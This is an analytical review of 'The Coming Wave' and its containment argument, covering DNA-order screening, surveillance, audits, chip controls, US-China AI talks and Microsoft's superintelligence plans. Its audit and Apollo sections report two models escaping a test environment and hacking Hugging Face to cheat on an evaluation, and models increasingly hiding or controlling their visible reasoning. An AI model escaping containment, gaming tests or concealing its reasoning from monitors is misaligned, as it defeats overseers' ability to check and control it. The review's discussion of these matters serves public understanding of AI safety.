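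Active Site's trial comes closest to directly testing what Aum was missing, and it suggests that a good adviser did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But it tested novices with models that are now several generations old. A trained biologist with a late-2026 model is probably more worrying.

Bhaskar told Schroders that the same technologies would strengthen defences, for example by helping people detect a new virus and create vaccines "incredibly quickly". Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but trials and authorisation took until December. To get vaccines to people sooner, AI would have to speed up testing and manufacturing too.

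### Checking the orders

An attacker also needs DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs. Many large suppliers voluntarily screen DNA-synthesis orders, comparing each one with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. They worked with suppliers to improve the software, which then caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins.

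A 2024 US framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for mandatory screening with enforcement. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require suppliers themselves to screen, whoever the customer is. The European Commission had proposed a similar duty in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025. There is wide agreement that suppliers should screen, but governments have been slow to require it by law.

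### Who would have to be watched

Suleyman and Bhaskar expect some governments to react to these dangers with mass surveillance, and they imagine a drift towards "everything and everyone being watched, all the time". If one person with cheap equipment could kill millions, police would have to find that person before the crime, and since it could be anyone, they would have to monitor everyone's purchases, computers and conversations. Air University's review grants that a surveillance state is plausible but criticizes the book's treatment of it as superficial.

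The book's reasoning holds only if people can do the dangerous work anywhere, with materials that everybody has. Synthetic biology has not reached that point. Screening DNA orders means monitoring a limited number of companies rather than every home, and manufacturers can build the same checks into benchtop synthesisers. The checks would help even if a person used a freely downloadable AI model to make a plan, since that person would still need the DNA. But governments have to require them before unscreened machines become common, because recalling machines is much harder than regulating their sale.

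Purely digital harm is harder to prevent because somebody who uses a downloaded model to break into hospital computers never has to order anything. Hospitals can still repair their systems without spying on the public, though they may not do it quickly enough.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an argument with a similar structure in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from household materials.

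Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing serious harm, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few willing to destroy everything. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

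Bostrom's claim is conditional, and he does not say which technology would be the black ball. The book names AI and synthetic biology and expects trouble within decades. Suleyman and Bhaskar disagree with Bostrom more sharply over surveillance. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and estimates that it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse it, but thinks it might be worth having if the alternative were devastation. Suleyman and Bhaskar regard such a system as a dystopia, which they treat as a disaster alongside catastrophe.

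Bostrom states the stakes more honestly. Mass surveillance is bad, but a billion deaths would be worse, and a society that really faced those two options would have to choose between them. A defender of the book could reply that a tyranny with perfect surveillance might never end, which would make the two outcomes harder to rank. Either way, the first step is to find out whether narrower controls work.

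### Stagnation and collapse

Bostrom also recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. The book's warning about stagnation makes this sound riskier than it is. Bhaskar stated the warning most strongly on the Hear This Idea podcast in 2022, when he said that every past civilisation that stagnated had eventually collapsed, and added that "we know for sure".

The phrase "sooner or later" makes the claim almost impossible to test. Nearly every past civilisation has ended, including the inventive ones, so supporting the claim would require showing that stagnant societies collapsed sooner. Ancient Egypt changed slowly by modern standards and lasted about three thousand years. Tokugawa Japan did not collapse during its two centuries of isolation. Foreign pressure ended that isolation, which is a reason for a country not to stop alone but doesn't count against all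 countries stopping together.

The historian Joseph Tainter offers Bhaskar better support. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, that each addition brings a smaller return, and that they become vulnerable when the burdens outgrow the benefits. New technology, especially new energy, can postpone this vulnerability. Bhaskar made a related point about India, asking how anyone could tell its people that they can't have the energy that rich countries have used for decades. That is a strong reason to want better energy technology, but it hardly proves that slower technological development would lead to collapse.

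Luca Righetti, one of the hosts, brought up an argument from the economics of existential risk. If an asteroid has some fixed chance of hitting Earth each year, a society that never learns to deflect asteroids will eventually be hit. This counts against stopping forever, but only weakly against a short pause. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a ten-year delay would add a risk of about one in 100,000.

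Pausing one technology is also not the same as general stagnation. Most countries forbid doctors to create babies with edited genes, and medicine has kept advancing. Fin Moorhouse, the other host, made the same point by suggesting that society could fund less research on autonomous weapons and more on governing AI. The best reply is that AI is a special case, because it speeds up research in so many other fields that pausing it would slow them all. But they would slow only to roughly the pace of the early 2020s, when science was still advancing, and researchers could keep using existing models.

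One of Bhaskar's own figures also weakens his warning. He told Schroders that if the world economy grew only a third as much over the next fifty years as in the last fifty, it would still reach about $300 trillion, roughly three times its size in 2023. In the same interview he ruled out a global pause, saying it was "not going to happen". He may be right, but this political objection does not show that a pause would do harm if governments agreed on one.

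### A state under pressure from both sides

Someone has to enforce whatever controls people choose, and the book gives this job mainly to the nation-state. It describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens accept that only the state may use force, and in return expect order, public services, and the benefits of new technology without too many of its harms. SuperSummary's study guide *The Coming Wave Part 3, Chapters 9-12 Summary & Analysis* summarizes the book's reasons for saying this bargain is already in trouble. Since 2010, more countries have become less democratic than more democratic. Trust in government has fallen, particularly in the United States, and the book links widening inequality and blocked social mobility to political violence.

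The coming wave then adds what the book calls "fragility amplifiers", such as misinformation, automated attacks, accidents and lost jobs. It also moves power from the state to individuals and AI companies. Bhaskar asked the Schroders panel to consider the lawyers, advisers and staff who get things done for a chief executive. AI could give everyone a team like that, including people with bad goals. The firms that build the most advanced AI could become as powerful as governments. The book compares them to the East India Company, which began as a trading business and ended up ruling much of India with its own army.

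Bhaskar called this "essentially a contradiction", and said that he and Suleyman wanted to be open about it. It is less contradictory than he suggested, because a few companies control the newest models while slightly older ones spread to everyone. Both the companies and the wider public can therefore gain power at the state's expense.

The book predicts that the same technologies would weaken some states but strengthen authoritarian governments, which could use AI to watch and police their citizens. A state can therefore break the bargain by being too weak to keep people safe, which leads towards catastrophe, or by being so strong that it no longer needs their consent, which leads towards dystopia.

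Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood, who reviewed the book for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2025, think it relies on the wrong institution. They argue that no country can expect to contain such widely available power alone, and that competition between countries is a large part of the problem. They want states to give up some sovereignty, through anything from modest cooperation to a world government. Their diagnosis is right, but they overstate their disagreement with the book. States have to enforce treaties at home after negotiating them, so a government that cannot inspect its own laboratories would be little use to an international body.

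### Pessimism aversion

The book argues that few people take this dilemma seriously because of pessimism aversion, a tendency, strongest among elites, to ignore, play down or reject accounts that seem too negative. Someone with pessimism aversion rejects a conclusion because it is frightening. An ordinary optimist may instead have looked at the evidence and concluded that things will probably go well, and someone who disagrees for a reason can say which premise is false.

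The book's main example blurs that last difference. At the seminar on DNA synthesisers, audience members objected that dangerous diseases must be hard to create, and that somebody could lock down the databases and secure the hardware. Suleyman and Bhaskar present these remarks as griping and hedging. They may have sounded that way in the room, but they are also serious objections. Active Site's trial gives some support to the first, and building checks into DNA synthesisers is a way of securing the hardware.

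Critics fairly complain that the label "pessimism aversion" lets an author dismiss objections as symptoms instead of answering them. Fear can also bias people towards pessimism, and alarming books sell well. In the book's defence, Suleyman admits that his background in AI biases him about whether any of this matters, invites refutation, and says he was stuck in pessimism aversion for too long. The idea is useful for checking one's own thinking, but it is a poor way to win an argument, because a person can reject a frightening claim for bad reasons and still be right.

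In their review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs doubt that any nation or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI projects everywhere. They ask whether Suleyman is himself showing pessimism aversion when he hopes for containment. They have grounds to ask, because the book's first chapter ends with the insistence that "for all our sakes, containment must be possible". The need for containment is a good reason to attempt it, but it is not evidence that the attempt will succeed.

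## The ten steps toward containment and what has happened since

*The Coming Wave* argues for most of its length that containment is not possible, but its next-to-last chapter is called "Containment Must Be Possible", and the last one sets out ten steps toward it. "Containment is not possible", which Bhaskar called a "provocation", was once the book's working title, and the Australian bookshop Abbey's has a listing under that title.

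Read literally, the two chapter titles contradict each other. The book avoids the contradiction by limiting the first claim to "our current world", which leaves room for containment in a world with better institutions. "Must" expresses a hope, because needing containment does not make it achievable, but there is a practical argument for trying. When the alternatives are this bad, even a small chance of success justifies a lot of effort, provided the effort itself does little harm. That argument supports safety research and audits much better than it supports anything close to mass surveillance.

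### What the steps would require

In the book's order, the steps are:

1. Technical safety: governments and companies pay for an "Apollo program on AI safety and biosafety". The book suggests a law making leading developers spend at least a fifth of their research budgets on safety.
2. Audits: outsiders check that safety measures work, so developers have to let them in.
3. Choke points: governments restrict scarce inputs, such as advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
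4. Makers: critics of the technology help to build it instead of only writing about it.
5. Businesses: companies adopt structures that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Governments: states hire engineers, build technology themselves, set standards and license the most powerful systems.
7. Alliances: countries negotiate treaties with limits that apply across borders, as they did for nuclear weapons.
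8. Culture: researchers admit failures openly and take precaution seriously.
9. Movements: the public organises to demand containment, which would help create the "we" that Bhaskar found missing in 2022.
10. Coherence: all these measures reinforce one another and leave no gaps.

A government could start funding safety research or restricting chips within a year, but nobody can create a culture or a popular movement by order. Coherence is an odd thing to count as a step, because it is a condition for the plan to work.

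Bhaskar described the plan more loosely. He told Schroders that "containment is like a puzzle with all these different pieces", and hoped that enough people would work on different pieces for them to add up to something. He expected technical improvements, new kinds of audit and gradually better regulation, but not a global pause or a single code of human values that everybody would build into AI. He pointed out that terrorists believe they are on the side of right. Containment has an advantage here because people who disagree about ethics can still agree that somebody should be able to switch a system off, though they may disagree about who that should be.

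How much partial containment helps depends on the danger. Somebody who wants to release an engineered virus might have to get past the safeguards on an AI model, then the screening of DNA orders, then vaccines and public health measures. If each layer independently stopped 80 percent of attempts, fewer than one in a hundred would get past all three, and every extra layer would help. Partial containment is less useful against the release of a dangerous open-weight model, because if nine countries forbid the release and a tenth allows it, people everywhere can download the file. Coherence matters a great deal here, and separate groups working on separate measures are unlikely to produce it.

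### Is AI safety like going to the Moon?

Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, reviewing the book for Issues in Science and Technology, call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They mainly criticize the Apollo comparison, citing the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country able to put a man on the Moon could not lift its own people out of poverty. NASA had one goal, one funder and an obvious test of success. Mitcham and Fuchs call international AI safety a "wicked problem", a planners' term for a problem where the people involved disagree about what would count as a solution.

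The best reply is that parts of AI safety are engineering problems. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026), two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, reached the open internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. Keeping a model inside a test environment is a technical problem, and more money and talent would help.

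But Suleyman (2025) has since conceded much of the larger point in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He writes that people would have to contain and align a self-improving system "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity", and that every laboratory and government would have to take part. Aviation safety would be a better model than Apollo, which ended when the astronauts came home, because investigators study each crash and near miss for as long as people fly. The comparison is still limited, since aviation can survive its accidents and people might not survive a failure to contain such a system.

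### Too alarmed, or not alarmed enough

Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed the book for Air University, thinks it is "overly alarmist". He also calls most of the steps grandiose and largely unattainable because of the bureaucracy and cost involved. The second complaint doesn't support the first, since a danger can be real and still be expensive to prevent. The cost objection also applies more to a new treaty organisation, which would be a huge undertaking, than to checking DNA orders, which many suppliers already do. Worley accepts the steps as a starting point for discussion, which is roughly how the book presents them.

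Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more alarmed than Suleyman and Bhaskar. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence would lead to human extinction and call for an immediate halt to its development. They were not reviewing *The Coming Wave*, but their argument counts against its gradual approach. Making incremental progress on ten measures and learning from failures is a poor plan if the first uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

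Bhaskar may be right that a global halt will not happen, but that does not make the gradual approach safe. Enforcing a halt would itself require control over chips, inspectors with access to data centres, and a treaty, so people who want one also have reason to build choke points, audits and alliances, even if they think the rest of the list is too timid.

Another weakness of the list is that it neither ranks the steps nor explains what happens when somebody refuses to take one. Its defenders can say that a broad programme has to leave details to others, but governments with limited attention need to know which steps are most urgent. A choke point, for example, works only until rivals build their own supply, while a culture of openness can take decades to form.

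Another objection is that the authors have a stake in the AI industry. Licensing usually burdens a start-up more than a large company with a legal department, and the advice that "critics should become makers" is convenient for someone who already is one. Mitcham and Fuchs note that Suleyman presents himself as the model. A motive does not make an argument false, though, and the book's proposals on research budgets and outside audits would cost large developers money too. A fair way to judge the authors is by which limits they accept when those limits cost them money.

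### Choke points: months, at best

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before the book came out, and tightened the rules a year later. The restrictions hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

The US government has not applied these restrictions consistently, however. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and then allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. By selling exemptions, the government is using the choke point to gain income and bargaining power rather than to make AI safer.

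Chinese developers have stayed close behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model with a lag of about two months, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, which might have caught up completely with unlimited chips, but a two-month lag gives regulators very little time. The controls also differ more fundamentally from what the book had in mind. They aim to slow one country while American laboratories carry on at full speed, and a choke point gives more time for safety only if the leaders slow down too.

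### Audits: more access, less understanding

There has been more progress on audits. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute in November 2023, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreements with developers were voluntary, and neither institute had the power to stop a release.

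The European Union has gone further toward compulsion. According to Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Suleyman helped to found, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to disclose information to regulators and to businesses that build on their models. The group wants more guidance on what developers should tell the public, to help independent researchers evaluate the models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also asked for independent audits and tamper-proof logs, according to Free Press Journal's *'Trust The Model The Least'*.

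An auditor could have every file and still not know why a model did what it did, so access may be the easier part of an audit. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The July escape is a further worry because it happened during a safety-related test.

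### Alliances: talks without limits

In the Schroders interview, Bhaskar welcomed the news that the United States and China had opened a channel for talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed at a higher level in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary,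 Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

This is almost nothing compared with the Montreal Protocol, which gave countries dates for phasing out named chemicals. It compares better with early nuclear arms control. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. An incident channel is a plausible beginning, but so far neither country has given up anything it wanted to build.

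### Did the book change policy?

In 2023 the judges of the business book prize run by the Financial Times and Schroders put *The Coming Wave* on their shortlist of six, but gave the award to Amy Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong*. *The Coming Wave*'s own website carries praise from Bill Gates and from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the book "a practical and optimistic roadmap". Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood criticise its focus on the nation-state in their Joint Force Quarterly review, but recommend it to the American armed forces. This reception is evidence that people admired the book, but not that it changed any law.

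Suleyman also had access to governments around the time the book was published. Inflection AI was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and he attended the international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. But he had this access as the head of an AI company, and the White House event took place before the book went on sale.

Bhaskar's account makes it less likely that the book had a large influence. He said that he and Suleyman had watched AI rise up the political agenda while they were writing, and that governments and companies had responded far more strongly than he had expected. Two years earlier, he would not have believed that President Biden would be signing executive orders on AI. Biden signed the main one on 30 October 2023, eight weeks after the book appeared, which is hardly enough time for a book to shape a long and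 technical order.

That order required developers to notify the government when they trained models above a computing threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. It was the closest thing the United States had to a national version of the audit step. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Bhaskar had been right that governments could move quickly, but a president can issue or revoke an executive order alone.

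### Humanist superintelligence

Bhaskar said in 2023 that he and Suleyman had been careful to limit their book to AI short of superintelligence. In November 2025, Suleyman announced a team at Microsoft AI to build superintelligence. Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), interpreted the move as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race. By August 2026, Ali Farhadi was leading the team, and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reports that he describes its long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

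Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always serves people. These systems would mostly specialise in one domain, such as medicine or energy, and would have limited freedom to act alone. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, he told Albergotti (2025) that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". He has also promised to stop work on any system that might "run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*.

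In September 2026 Microsoft put some of this into a draft code of conduct for its models. Its main demands are that the AI never resist correction or shutdown, communicate in ways humans can understand, and treat any breach of the code as a failure (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). These aims are useful, but Microsoft wrote the code itself and can change it.

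Suleyman and Bhaskar are writing a second book together, provisionally titled *Humanist Superintelligence*. The Bodley Head, which published *The Coming Wave* in Britain, has bought the UK rights. The Bookseller's report of the deal gives no publication date, but says the book picks up where the last one stopped, with the arrival of superintelligence and the questions raised by machines that seem conscious. Suleyman said in December 2026 that a model cannot suffer, and that a model which first asked how it felt would make the control problem much harder (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*).

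Humanist superintelligence applies part of the containment thesis. Specialised systems would be less omni-use, and limits on independent action would reduce autonomy, so the programme addresses two of the four features that, according to the first book, make AI hard to contain. It also follows the advice that critics should become makers.

Suleyman's examples may be less specialised than they sound. His leading one is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that he says solved 85 percent of a set of very hard medical cases, compared with about 20 percent for doctors. It did this by directing OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model. If narrow products run on general models, somebody still has to build and contain the general models. Another of his examples, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and get things done, is hardly narrow.

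The programme uses "containment" differently from the first book, where it meant society's ability to control a technology, whoever made it. At Microsoft it mostly means control over the company's own models, for instance by testing that they communicate only in language humans understand, as The Week's *Microsoft pursues digital intelligence ‘aligned to human values’ in shift from OpenAI* describes. Suleyman admits that less safe systems might develop faster, and that solving this would take coordination between companies and governments. Until they coordinate, Microsoft is another well-funded competitor in the rivalry that, according to the first book, makes containment so hard. Suleyman told Lichtenberg's interviewer that Microsoft deliberately stays two or three months behind the leaders, but he said this was because being in front is expensive.

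Until shortly before the superintelligence team began, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing its own human-level general AI and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). The cap was commercial, and it did little to contain AI because OpenAI could keep building. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" and launched the team once it was gone.
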